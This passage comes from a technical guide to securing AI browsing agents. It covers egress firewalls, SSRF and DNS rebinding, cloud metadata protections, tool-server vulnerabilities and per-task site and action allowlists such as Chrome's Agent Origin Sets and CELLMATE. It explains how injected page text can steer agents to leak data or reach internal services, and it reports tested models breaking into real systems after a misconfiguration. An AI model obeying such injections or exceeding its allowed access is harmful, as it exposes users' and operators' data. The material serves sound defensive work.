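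Data can also leak before the browser connects to a site, because the browser's DNS query contains the host's name. If an attacker runs the DNS server for a domain, an injected instruction can make the agent look up a name in that domain that contains private data. AWS recommends also filtering DNS queries. A proxy can also prevent the leak by checking each name before looking it up itself.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply rules to a request's path and method. It acts as the website for the browser and opens its own encrypted connection to the real site. The training environment described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on an AI model, uses such a proxy with an ordered list of rules on host, path and method. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* filters by domain and needs decryption if the operator also wants to filter by path.

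The browser accepts such a proxy only if it trusts the proxy's certificate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another training environment where the developers had to install their certificate in several places because different programs keep separate lists of trusted authorities. Programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site (certificate pinning) did not work with the proxy.

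The operator also has to stop traffic from bypassing the proxy. A proxy setting in the browser is not enough, because WebRTC can bypass it and other programs may ignore it. Some settings also include exceptions. An example in *Networking and Security*, an older Playwright guide, exempts `.com`, so anyone who copied it would send a large part of the web past the filter. If a firewall blocks every connection except those to the proxy, the affected pages fail to load and the operator can notice the mistake.

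A rule change may not affect connections that are already open. If an operator removes the help chat's host from the allowlist, an existing WebSocket may continue to carry messages. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* closes every connection from the old policy before it reports that the new policy is in force.

### Whether egress control is worth its costs

Egress control still works when the limits inside the browser fail. Playwright's older guide warned users never to browse untrusted content with the library, because a page might break out of the browser and run code on the machine. Such code could remove an extension or ignore the automation library, but it would still have to get past a firewall on another machine. Makers of software-level limits accept this argument. OpenClaw states that complete prevention requires egress isolation or a proxy that enforces the policy, and agent-browser recommends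 network controls for users who need a boundary below the browser. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, has a guard inside the program but requires additional operating-system controls for classified work.

The main disadvantage is that rules about hosts are often too coarse for the task. A firewall that permits the shop can't distinguish viewing the basket from paying for it. *Avalon-M1* describes a case in which even a sensible host was too broad. Its coding agents had to fix bugs in programs and were allowed to download packages, but the public Go package server also offered later versions of the same programs, which could contain the fix.

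Decrypting traffic at the proxy makes finer rules possible, but it also means that anyone who takes control of the proxy can read the passwords, card numbers and private messages passing through it. Many companies already run this risk because they decrypt their employees' web traffic, but a private user would be taking it on for the sake of the agent.

Meng and colleagues point out that egress control can also disrupt other programs. If the agent works in the user's own browser, a firewall can't tell whether the agent or the user opened a page. An allowlist for an agent buying a lamp would then also keep the user from reading the news. The operator can avoid this by giving the agent a separate machine or container, but that environment lacks the user's existing logins. Egress control is therefore better suited to hosted browsers than to products such as Claude in Chrome.

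Setting up the firewall takes less effort than maintaining it. AWS's version needs several subnetworks and four routing tables, but a template creates them in about ten minutes. After that, the operator has to find the hosts that pages need but the allowlist omits. AWS's documentation pages, for example, depend on files from awsstatic.com and cloudfront.net. Like cdn.jsdelivr.net, cloudfront.net also serves files from unrelated parties.

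A firewall also gives false confidence if some of the traffic doesn't pass through it. In AWS's product, a firewall that serves several private networks inspects only the traffic from its own network by default, and the rest bypasses the site list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, after a misconfiguration left a supposedly closed environment connected to the internet. Operators can catch many such errors by trying to open a forbidden site from inside the environment before the agent starts, and again after every change to the network. AWS's instructions include a short test with two permitted sites and two forbidden ones. A thorough test would also try a redirect, a WebSocket and a direct connection to an IP address, because a filter that blocks an ordinary page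 may still let these through.

For an agent that handles private data in a hosted browser, it is usually best to combine a firewall that filters by host with request interception that enforces rules about paths and methods. The firewall limits the damage if the interception misses a request, and the operator need not decrypt any traffic. In a browser that the user shares with the agent, an extension or an administrator's policy is more practical, although the policy leaves images and background requests unchecked.

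## Keeping the agent's browser away from internal addresses

An agent that compares products or researches the news needs much of the public web, so its operator often can't write a site allowlist. The operator can still block a few destinations that such a task never needs: the machine running the browser, the private network around it, and the cloud provider's internal services. The rule has to check the IP address, because an ordinary-looking domain name can resolve to any of these destinations.

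The rule defends against server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker misuses a program's network access. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page on Mozilla's reference site for web developers, gives the example of a web application that fetches an image from any address a visitor enters. If the visitor enters the address of an internal administration page, the server fetches that page and sends it to the visitor. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, put SSRF on its 2021 list of the ten main risks for web applications after it came first in a community survey (*A10:2021*, 2021).

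### Why a browsing agent invites this attack

The image fetcher has one risky input, which its programmers can restrict to a few image hosts. A browsing agent, however, routinely opens addresses that web pages suggest, so an attacker can exploit it without a software flaw by writing text that persuades it to follow a link.

An attacker may also get more out of an agent than out of ordinary SSRF, where the reply sometimes stays hidden and the attacker has to infer what is there from status codes or response times, according to MDN. An agent reads the internal page, can fill in its forms, and can type what it has read into a page the attacker controls. The same-origin policy keeps a hostile page's script from reading a reply from the user's router, but an agent can open the router's page itself and read it. Many internal services also have no password, because whoever set them up assumed that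 only trusted people could connect.

What an attacker can gain depends on where the browser runs:

| Location | What the browser can reach | A serious outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Container in a cloud | Other programs in the container, neighbouring machines, the cloud's metadata service | Theft of credentials for the operator's cloud account |
| Computer on a company network | Wikis, payroll, build servers, administration pages | Theft or alteration of company data |
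| Private laptop | Unfinished websites, the browser's debugging interface, the home router, sometimes an employer's network over a VPN | Control of the browser or of devices at home |

A cloud browser cannot reach the user's home or office network, but the operator must protect the cloud account. Some products combine cloud and local browsers. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research, can use a cloud browser for public sites and automatically start a local one for private addresses. This suits a developer who wants the agent to look at an unfinished website on a laptop. But Nous Research's *Browser Automation* points out that if Hermes runs on a rented server, the agent can browse that server's internal services and the network around it.

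### The ranges to block

Network engineers write a range as an address followed by a slash and the number of leading bits that stay fixed. In 10.0.0.0/8, the first eight bits are fixed, so the range contains every address that starts with 10. Nous Research's *Security*, which documents Hermes Agent's safeguards, lists the main ranges. Most have a counterpart in IPv6, the newer system of longer addresses.

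| Type | IPv4 | IPv6 | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1 | Programs on the same machine, such as test servers, databases and debugging interfaces |
| Private network | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | fc00::/7 | Routers, printers, intranet sites |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 | Directly connected devices; the cloud metadata service at 169.254.169.254 |
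| Shared | 100.64.0.0/10 | None | Machines on some VPNs, such as Tailscale |
| Unspecified | 0.0.0.0 | :: | On many systems, the same machine |

Lists of blocked addresses are often incomplete. Blocking only 127.0.0.1 leaves almost 17 million other loopback addresses open, many of which lead to the same machine on common systems. On AWS, the metadata service has a second address, fd00:ec2::254, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. A rule against link-local addresses misses it because it is in the private IPv6 range. Some IPv6 addresses contain an IPv4 address so that older and newer networks can exchange traffic. OpenClaw's developers had to block three such formats (NAT64, 6to4 and Teredo) because they offered a way around the IPv4 rules, according to the code change record *fix(browser): unify SSRF guard path for navigation*.

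Local files need a separate rule because a `file://` address opens a document on the disk of the machine running the browser, so there is no host to look up or IP address to test. The first version of OpenClaw's guard approved every scheme other than http and https, which let the agent open blank pages but would also have approved a file address. Playwright MCP blocks file addresses unless the operator permits unrestricted file access. A safer rule than OpenClaw's first version accepts only http, https and the blank page.

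Security guides usually advise against using blocklists to prevent SSRF. *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, which reproduces OWASP's advice, recommends a list of permitted destinations and warns that attackers have tools for getting past deny lists. This is good advice for the image fetcher, but an agent on the open web can't follow it. A blocklist of internal address ranges still has fewer weaknesses than a blocklist of sites, because an attacker can't create a new private range. The known ways around such a blocklist mostly exploit differences between the address as written and the machine the browser finally contacts.

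### What newer metadata services demand

A metadata service gives software on a rented cloud machine information about that machine. On AWS it also supplies temporary credentials for the role the operator has assigned to the machine, so programmers don't have to store passwords in their code. The original version, IMDSv1, answers any simple request from the machine, so a browser running there can display the credentials as text if it opens the right URL.

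An attacker used this route in the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One. *Server Side Request Forgery*, a University of Wisconsin text on the breach, describes how a misconfigured web application firewall forwarded a request to the metadata service and the attacker used the credentials it returned to get further into the bank's systems.

AWS introduced a second version, IMDSv2, later that year. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes its demands:

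- The software must first send a PUT request, a type that websites and browsers seldom use, to get a secret token. A token lasts up to six hours.
- Every later request must carry the token in a header, an extra line of data sent along with the request.
- The service issues no token if the request has the header that proxies normally add when they forward traffic.
- The reply with the token may travel only one network hop by default, so it gets lost if another machine has forwarded the request.

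Opening an address, clicking a link or following a redirect sends a plain GET request without a token, so an agent that can only click and type cannot get the credentials if the machine accepts only IMDSv2. The protection is weaker if the agent can run its own JavaScript. A script can send PUT requests and set headers, and the same-origin policy doesn't restrict it if the open page belongs to the metadata service.

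A hop limit of 1 stops the metadata service's reply from reaching a container with its own network, because the reply needs an extra hop to get there. But Amazon Linux 2023, AWS's standard operating system, sets the limit to 2 so that software in containers can use the service. An operator who runs the agent's browser in such a container should set the limit back to 1 if nothing else there needs credentials. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* warns that a limit of 1 can cause problems for containers that need them. Nous Research recommends either a limit of 1 or a firewall rule blocking the metadata address. The operator can also switch the service off, or assign the machine no role so that there are no credentials to steal.

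### A sound check, step by step

A check on internal addresses has six parts, and leaving out any of them opens a way around it.

1. **Parse the address.** The software reads the scheme and host by the browser's own rules. Mistakes here can defeat everything that follows, as the flaw in Browser Use showed. Browsers also accept unusual spellings of an IP address, such as a single large number, so the software has to convert the host to its standard form first.
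2. **Resolve the name.** It asks DNS for all IPv4 and IPv6 addresses of the host. One name can have several, and the browser may use any of them.
3. **Test every address.** If a name leads to one public address and to 10.0.0.5, the software refuses it. A check that tests only the first answer would sometimes approve this name and sometimes refuse it, depending on the order of the answers.
4. **Connect to an address that passed.** The software must not look up the name again, because the answer may have changed.
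5. **Repeat the check after each redirect.** A public page can forward the browser to an internal address, and MDN lists this among the usual ways around a check of the first address.
6. **Refuse if anything goes wrong.** A failed lookup or an address that the software can't interpret counts as forbidden.

Python's standard library can report whether an address is public, so programmers don't have to write the range test themselves. An example in dipsylala, a collection of secure coding examples, uses this function to reject private, loopback, link-local, shared and reserved addresses with one check. It still checks the metadata address separately, mainly to show later readers of the code why the test is there.

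The fourth step is the hardest for a browsing agent. A program that downloads a file can open the connection itself and choose the IP address, but an agent's software normally gives the browser a full URL, and the browser does its own lookup. OpenClaw's first guard resolved the name, tested the results, and then passed the original URL to Playwright, so the browser could have connected to a different IP address from the one the guard tested.

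### DNS rebinding

An attacker can bring about this difference on purpose. In DNS rebinding, a name changes its IP address between the check and the connection. The attacker owns a domain and runs the DNS server that answers questions about it, so the attacker decides what each lookup returns:

1. The agent's software asks for the name's address and receives that of the attacker's public server.
2. The address is public, so the software approves it.
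3. The browser looks up the same name a moment later and receives an internal address.
4. The browser connects to the internal service under the approved name.

Checking the name can't detect a switched address, because the name stays the same. The attacker can also switch the name to an internal address after the page has loaded. A page's origin doesn't include the IP address, so the browser treats the internal service as part of the attacker's website. A script on the attacker's page can then send requests to that service and read the replies, without any help from the agent.

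Daniel Thatcher, a researcher at the security firm Intruder, tried the technique on the firm's own product in 2023. The product took screenshots of customers' websites with automated browsers, so it resembled a browsing agent in a cloud. According to Hackread's *Cybersecurity Firm Hacks Itself, Finds DNS Flaw Leak AWS Credentials*, a redirect to the metadata service would have failed because the service required a PUT request, which a redirect can't produce. Rebinding got around this restriction, and Thatcher reports in *We Hacked Ourselves With DNS Rebinding* that he obtained low-privilege AWS credentials. The damage would have been small because Intruder had other defences, but the case shows that the address check is still necessary with IMDSv2.

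Keeping the time between the check and the connection very short doesn't solve the problem. The simplest form of the attack has to wait for the browser to look up the name again, but Intruder's *Tricks for Reliable Split-Second DNS Rebinding in Chrome and Safari* presents faster methods for Chrome, Edge and Safari that work when IPv6 is available.

Two measures stop DNS rebinding from reaching internal addresses. The browser can send all its traffic through a proxy that looks up each name once, checks the resulting address and connects to exactly that address. Or a firewall can refuse connections to internal ranges, whatever name the browser used. This works against rebinding because the connection must still go to the internal address. IP addresses are a poor basis for a list of permitted sites, but they work well for blocking internal ranges, which are few and almost never change.

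A firewall on another machine can't block loopback traffic, because that traffic never leaves the computer. The operator can add a rule on the computer itself, or run the browser in a container where no other valuable service is listening. Even in a container, the browser's own debugging interface may have a loopback address, and the OpenClaw navigation flaw allowed access to that interface. If the browser uses a proxy, the proxy needs the same rules, because it may be able to reach internal services that the browser can't.

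### How OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Chrome apply the rule

OpenClaw blocks private and other special addresses by default. It at first had several separate ways of opening a page, and the change that introduced the browser guard sent new tabs, CDP commands and Playwright navigation through one shared check. An operator can switch the block off with the setting dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork, which was originally called allowPrivateNetwork and still works under that name. The new name makes the risk clear to anyone who reads the configuration later, but it won't stop somebody from copying the line from a forum.

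Hermes Agent, by contrast, began blocking internal addresses in its browser in March 2026. Its tools for downloading pages and analysing images already refused them, but the browser had checked only a site blocklist. Nous Research's *fix(security): add SSRF protection to browser_navigate* (2026) made the browser tool test each address before opening it and test the final address again afterwards. If a redirect had led to an internal page, the tool switched to a blank page and returned an error, so the model couldn't read the content. In a first draft of the fix, the browser would have opened every address if the checking module failed to load. The developers changed this so that it would open none.

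A user soon complained that the change had completely broken the cycle of testing and fixing a local website. The rule has since become much looser. With the default setting, which forbids private addresses, Hermes now behaves as follows:

| Route | Private or loopback address | Cloud metadata address |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of pages, images and videos | Refused | Refused |
| Cloud browser, default routing | Opens in a local browser | Refused if the agent writes it out |
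| Cloud browser, local routing switched off | Refused | Refused if the agent writes it out |
| Local browser and local terminal | Opens | Refused if the agent writes it out |
| Terminal commands | Opens | Opens |

Nous Research justifies the exception for local browsers by saying that the browser reaches nothing the terminal can't. This is a good argument if an attacker fully controls the agent, since the attacker could fetch the same page with a terminal command. It is weaker if a hostile page only redirects the browser, because the redirect puts the internal page's content into the model's input without any decision by the model. The attacker still has to get that content out, but the model now has only one chance to refuse instead of two.

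The metadata check in Hermes is also limited. The agent now controls its browser by writing Python code, and the software searches that code for forbidden addresses. The search misses any address that the code assembles while running. It also doesn't cover what the browser does afterwards, so a public page can redirect the browser to the metadata service. Nous Research acknowledges both gaps and advises operators to block the service at the network level as well.

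Chrome's protection has a different purpose, which is to prevent attacks on routers and similar devices (Thompson 2025, *Intent to Ship*). Since version 142, released in October 2025, a public website has needed the user's permission to contact the local network. The rule also covers requests from an intranet site to the user's own machine. Chrome's developers (2025) initially applied it to script requests, to images and other files that a page loads, and to navigation in embedded frames. WebSockets followed in Chrome 147, according to Localtonet, a company that sells network tunnels. The browser now has separate permissions for the local network and for loopback (MDN's *Local network access*), so a site allowed to reach a program on the user's computer doesn't also get access to the printer.

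This permission stops many attacks by a page's own scripts, and it makes rebinding harder because Chrome classifies a request by the IP address the name resolves to. However, the list of covered requests doesn't include opening an internal address as the main page of a tab, which is what a misled agent would do. The permission can therefore supplement a check on the agent's navigation but not replace it. An automated browser may also have nobody to answer the prompt. Chrome's developers announced a policy that lets administrators refuse the permission in advance, which would suit a browser that only an agent uses.

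### Who may call the tool server

Playwright MCP has two options with similar names and unrelated functions. The allowed-origins option lists the origins that the browser may contact. The allowed-hosts option lists the host names that callers may use to address the Playwright server, the program that receives the agent's tool calls. According to the copy of the documentation at Glama, the default is only the host on which the server listens. Entering shop.example.com under allowed-hosts therefore does not limit the agent's browsing, and entering an asterisk there to "allow all sites" turns off a protection against unknown callers.

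The names differ between products. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes another MCP server in which allowed-hosts and allowed-origins both restrict callers. Both allow any caller by default, and the server prints a warning when it starts.

A flaw in the Playwright MCP server, CVE-2025-9611, shows why the restriction on callers matters. The server can run as a separate program that listens on a port of the user's machine. Versions before 0.0.40 didn't check the Origin header, which identifies the origin of the page that sent a request. According to *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could use DNS rebinding to send commands to the server. The user only had to visit the attacker's website in an ordinary browser. The attacker could then point the website's name to the loopback address, which let a script on the page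 call the agent's tools.

This attack needs no prompt injection. The commands reach the tool server without passing through the model, so neither the model's training nor a classifier that inspects the model's actions can stop them. The attacker can use the agent's browser with whatever logins it has, and can also use the script tool if the server offers it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) rates the severity 8.8 under version 3.1 of the CVSS scale. The score under version 4.0 is 7.2, and both count as high.

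A header check works because the attacker can change where a name leads but can't make the user's browser report a different origin. But the check must cover every type of connection. Before version 0.16.0, Hermes Agent checked ordinary requests to its control server but not WebSocket connections. An attacker could use rebinding to enter commands or read the terminal's output, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53869* (2026). Requiring a secret key for every connection would add protection, because an attacker's website wouldn't have the key.

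### Exceptions for developers and employees

Blocking internal addresses barely affects ordinary users, since shops, newspapers and travel sites all have public addresses. Developers notice the block at once, because they test unfinished websites on their own machines, usually under the name localhost. Company employees lose the agent's help with the intranet, where they do much of their work.

Chrome's permission has caused similar trouble. Atlassian's *Chrome Local Network Access blocking Forge app frontend fetch requests* reports that some apps built for the company's products could no longer load data from local addresses. Chrome should have asked users for permission, but the prompt never appeared, so they could not grant it.

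An operator can permit individual hosts or switch the protection off. The settings in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent show how much the results differ:

| Setting | What it opens | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw: exception for localhost | The machine itself, on every port | The private network and the metadata service |
| OpenClaw: dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork | Private, internal and special addresses | Hosts on the operator's own blocklist |
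| Hermes: allow_private_urls | Private, loopback, link-local and shared addresses | Cloud metadata services |
| Hermes: fake_ip_ranges | A range that a local proxy uses for placeholders | All other internal addresses |

The last setting is for users whose local proxy answers every DNS query with a placeholder address from 198.18.0.0/15, a range reserved for network tests, and works out the real destination later. Without the setting, the check would treat every public website as internal and refuse it, and a frustrated user might well switch off the whole protection. Hermes lets the user declare the placeholder range, and ignores any declared range that overlaps with real internal addresses.

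Allowing exact exceptions is almost always better than switching off the block. Permitting localhost exposes the programs on one machine, but switching off the block also exposes the router, the office network and any other device nearby. Keeping the metadata service blocked in every case, as Hermes tries to do, is also sensible because hardly any browsing task needs it.

Even an exception for localhost is broader than most developers need. The test website may use port 3000 while a database tool and the browser's debugging interface use other ports on the same machine. OpenClaw's exceptions specify hosts without ports, so an exception for the website also covers the other programs. An exception for a single origin, which includes the port, could cover only the website. Exceptions for IP addresses are also a problem on laptops that change networks, because 192.168.1.1 may be the user's router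 at home and an unknown device in a hotel.

For intranet work, a company can run two separate agents, one that opens only the intranet and one that opens only the public web, with no shared browser or history. A stranger's web page then can't direct an agent that has access to internal services, but the employee has to copy information between the two by hand. Injected text inside the intranet, such as in a customer's message in a support system, is still a danger, but the agent that reads it can't open an outside website to send out what it finds.

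### GitHub's inverted list

GitHub applies the opposite rule to its Copilot cloud agent, which works on software projects. GitHub says the agent's browser can, by default, open only localhost and 127.0.0.1 within the agent's own environment. The agent starts the project's website there, looks at it and takes screenshots.

The rule makes sense because this environment contains little besides the project. The loopback address leads to the website the agent is supposed to test, while hostile text comes from the public web and stolen code could be sent there. The danger of an internal address depends on which services it reaches, so the same reasoning would fail on a developer's laptop, where other programs with private data also listen on loopback.

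GitHub's agentic workflows, which run AI agents automatically on a project, began with the same default and let operators add outside sites (GitHub's *Playwright*, April 2026). In the current version, localhost is always available, and operators must still add any outside sites. GitHub also tells the agent to have test servers listen only on 127.0.0.1, so that other machines can't connect to them.

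The inverted list can also block pages the agent needs. In *Enabling Copilot Agent PlayWright MCP Server external access*, a discussion on GitHub's community forum, a user asks how Copilot can test an app whose login page belongs to another company. The browser can open the app but not the login page, so the agent never gets past the first screen. An exception for the login provider's host would solve this without opening the rest of the web. A test account with its own password, or a simulated login inside the environment, would make the exception unnecessary but would take the developer some extra work.

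## Deciding which sites a task needs, and who decides

A user may ask an agent to buy a desk lamp today and book a dentist's appointment tomorrow, and these tasks share almost no sites. A single allowlist for both gives the agent access to the dentist's patient portal while it shops for lamps. A separate list for each task is safer, but an administrator, the vendor, a model or the user has to write it. Most products combine at least two of these.

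| Who decides | When | What this assumes | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Before any task, for a whole group | The group's tasks are predictable | The list covers everybody's work, so it is too wide for any one task |
| Vendor | Before any task, for all customers | The danger depends on the kind of site | The categories miss some sites, and ordinary sites such as webmail fit none of them |
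| Model | When the user makes the request, or as the task goes on | The request shows which sites are necessary | A vague request leaves the model guessing |
| User | During the task | The user knows which sites are necessary and pays attention | The user approves out of habit |

### Fixed lists and vendors' categories

An administrator's list works well for an agent that does the same job every day, such as copying invoices from three suppliers' sites into an accounting program. But a company-wide list has to cover everybody's work. If one department needs the payroll site and another needs a public forum, the list has to include both, and a malicious forum post could then send the agent to the payroll pages.

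Separate lists for separate groups reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes this approach for Codex, a coding agent that can also operate a browser. The administrator sets the default to allow or block and adds exceptions by origin. Each exception can set separate rules for access, uploads, downloads and CDP use, so an agent could download statements from a bank's site but upload nothing. If several rules match, a block takes precedence. But the software applies policies from top to bottom, and the option "Stops after match" makes it skip everything below, including the baseline for the whole workspace, so an administrator could accidentally lift a company-wide block for one group.

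Even if an administrator permits a site, the employee or an automatic review still has to approve it. An ordinary approval lasts for one turn (the agent's work on a single message) or one thread (the whole conversation), and it can't override an administrator's block.

Anthropic applies one site list to both its Chrome extension and its own built-in browser. Unlike most browser policies, the list restricts only the agent. If a person types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still opens, but Claude's tools don't work there. In organisations that have switched on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health data, the extension is off by default. Even after an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner permits some.

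Vendors' categories protect people who have no administrator. Anthropic requires permission for financial sites and bars Claude from adult sites and known piracy sites. It says it has probably missed some sites in these categories and asks users to report them. A small credit union or local clinic is easy to miss, although its customers would consider its site as sensitive as a large bank's.

Categories are also a poor guide to where an attack will come from. The text that hijacked Operator was on GitHub, which no vendor would bar. Anthropic's categories also leave out email accounts, which hold private messages and often receive password resets for other accounts. Categories are a useful minimum, but they can't replace deciding which sites a task needs.

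### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design for the agent in Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, limits the agent to origins that are relevant to the task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. For each session, Chrome is meant to keep two sets:

- **Read-only origins:** Gemini, Google's model, may receive their content but may not click or type there.
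- **Read-writable origins:** Gemini may also click and type.

In the example, the recipe site belongs in the first set and the grocer in the second. If the recipe page contains an advertisement in a frame from a third origin, Chrome doesn't pass the frame's content to the model, so an injection in the advertisement can't affect the model. The agent can enter data only at the grocer, so even if a comment under the recipe hijacked the agent, it couldn't type the user's home address into a form on the recipe site.

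A new origin gets into a set as follows:

1. The planner, which is the model that reads the pages and chooses the actions, proposes an origin.
2. A gating function judges whether the origin is relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so text on a page can't give it instructions directly.
3. If the gating function approves, Chrome adds the origin and opens the page.
4. If a page moves to a new origin by itself, for example through a redirect, the same check applies.

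The gating function for navigation is a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that reviews every action the planner proposes and can veto it. The critic receives only a summary of the action, such as its type and target. After repeated vetoes, the planner can return control to the user.

Shielding the gating function from web pages stops them from attacking it directly, but a page can still hijack the planner, which reads pages and writes the proposals that the function checks. An attacker can also register a domain name that suits the task, such as one that sounds like a grocer's, and the function has little else to base a decision on. Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well the method withstands malicious input.

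An address that the model writes can carry private data, so Chrome restricts such addresses to known, public ones, using a fixed rule instead of a model's judgement. The public address of a lamp's product page should pass this check, but the same address with the user's email added should fail. The rule applies to addresses the model writes, so the agent can presumably still reach a private page, such as the user's latest order, by clicking a link.

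Some decisions remain with the user. Chrome checks each destination against a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information, and prompts the user before the agent opens one. It also prompts the user before the agent signs in with a stored password. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. The weaker wording makes sense because software can match a site against a list exactly, but it needs a model to recognise that a button completes a purchase.

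Parker states that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so Chrome limited where the agent could act but didn't use the sets to limit what it could read. The advertisement on the recipe page could still have reached the model. This fits the tests that Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran some weeks later, in which Gemini read frames from other origins. Google does not appear to have announced a working read-only set since. The current help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, says that Gemini restricts its activity to the websites and actions relevant to the task, which would be true of either the first version or the full design.

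### CELLMATE: choosing actions as well as sites

Meng and colleagues consider Google's two sets too coarse because permission to click and type on a shop's site covers both filling a basket and paying for it. Their browser extension, CELLMATE, first selects the sites for a task and then the actions the agent may take on each.

It relies on an "agent sitemap", which names the requests that a site's pages can send. On GitLab, a platform for software projects, one request adds an SSH key, a credential that gives a programmer's computer access to the user's projects. A rule about this request doesn't depend on where a button appears on the screen. A map for Amazon could contain the actions ViewCart, UpdateCart and PlaceOrder. The site's developers or a trusted third party then write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition.

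Suppose a user asks the agent to view the cart on Amazon and check out if the total is under 50 dollars:

1. A model receives only this request and predicts the necessary sites, in this case amazon.com.
2. The model then receives the request together with Amazon's policies and picks the smallest sufficient set. It chooses the policy for viewing the cart and the one for purchases up to a limit, and enters 50 as the limit.
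3. The extension shows the user the chosen policies and the limit. The user can change them before confirming.
4. During the task, the extension compares every request with the map and lets only the chosen actions through. The permissions stay the same until the user changes them.

The model reads no web pages in the first two steps, so injected text can't add a site or an action. Each site's developers also list the other hosts their pages need, such as m.media-amazon.com for Amazon's images. These lists would spare operators much of the trial and error with content delivery networks.

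A condition that limits each order to 50 dollars would still permit two orders of 49 dollars, so CELLMATE can also count requests and permit only one order. The total on the page may be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, so the prototype slows down rapid changes until the page has updated.

Meng and colleagues tested three models on both decisions. The table gives the share of tasks with a completely correct answer. If the request named no site, the correct answer was an empty list.

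| Decision | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites, none named | 136 | 97.1% | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| Sites, one named | 205 | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Sites, two named | 205 | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sites, three named | 205 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Policies, retail | 149 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Policies, travel | 36 | 100% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Policies, software projects | 24 | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |

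The figures for sites are very good, but the task was easier than a shopping agent's. The requests usually named their sites, so the models mostly had to recognise a name and supply the domain, whereas a shopping agent may have to work out which shops sell a good desk lamp. When a request named no site, the models sometimes chose one anyway. When asked to post a question on the product page of a Sony television, they often answered sony.com, although many shops have such a page. The three models are about a year old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

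When choosing policies, the models sometimes left out permissions a task needed and sometimes added ones it didn't. One model did both when it confused a wishlist with a shopping cart because the request mentioned a price limit. When another request asked the agent to create a board of products and then rename it, the model granted permission only to create it. Filling in values such as a price limit was harder than choosing the policies. In 32 retail tasks with such values, Claude got everything right in 31, GPT-5.1 in 27 and Gemini in 26. The user could catch these mistakes at the confirmation step, if they read what they are confirming.

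Meng and colleagues tested the enforcement on two GitLab tasks from WASP, a prompt injection benchmark, in which the user wanted the agent to comment on an issue or vote for it. WASP's own attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. The researchers therefore wrote 12 scripts that pursued the attackers' goals directly, as if the attacker already fully controlled the agent. Among other things, the scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and register the attacker's SSH key. CELLMATE had permitted only reading and writing issues, and it blocked all 12 scripts.

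The test shows that CELLMATE blocks attacks that require a forbidden action, though it can't stop the misuse of permitted ones. The test didn't measure how often an agent can still complete its tasks under CELLMATE, because the researchers found no existing benchmark that could do so across many websites.

The 7.25% to 15% delay mentioned earlier is unlikely to bother anyone. It came to one to two seconds in total over 11 page visits, depending on the size of the map, and an agent usually spends far more time waiting for its model.

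The maps are a much bigger obstacle. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 functions, and somebody has to update a map when the site changes. If a map is incomplete or wrong, the agent falls back to the protection it would have had without CELLMATE. The researchers compare the work to writing documentation for programmers and expect websites to do it to protect their users. But Delta, United Airlines and Amazon prohibit agents from making purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026), and a company that doesn't want agents has no obvious reason to write a map for them. Volunteers could maintain maps for such sites, much as they maintain the lists that ad blockers use.

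CELLMATE also refuses vague requests. "Purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" is acceptable, but "purchase a coffee maker" gives the agent no permissions because it doesn't name a site. This is safe because any guess could give the agent access to a site the user never had in mind. But people often use an agent because they don't know where to buy something. They would have to choose the shops first or let another tool suggest them.

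### What a missing site costs

If the list omits a site that the task needs, the task fails or the user has to step in. Even if the software omits a necessary site in only 1% of tasks, the chance of at least one such error in 50 tasks is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50), assuming the errors are independent. At GPT-5.1's error rate with a single named site, 14 in 205, the chance would be about 97%.

The risk of failure also grows with the number of sites a task needs. If the software misses each necessary site 1% of the time, a task that needs three sites fails about 3% of the time. The errors are not independent, though, because people repeat their tasks. If a user's favourite shop relies on an unlisted login provider, every purchase there will fail until somebody adds the provider, while another user may never notice a problem.

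Complaints about blocked tasks push both vendors and administrators towards longer allowlists. Google said from the start that it would tune its gating function to reduce unnecessary friction. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026. Alexander Embiricos, who leads its product team for businesses, said users had criticised the cautious initial settings because the agents constantly asked for permission, Chaco Prensa reported in *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026).

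A good compromise is to start with a short list of sites and let the agent request additions during the task. A missing site then causes a short delay instead of a failed task, but someone or something has to judge each request. Chrome uses the gating function for this, while many other products prompt the user.

### What happens when users have to approve

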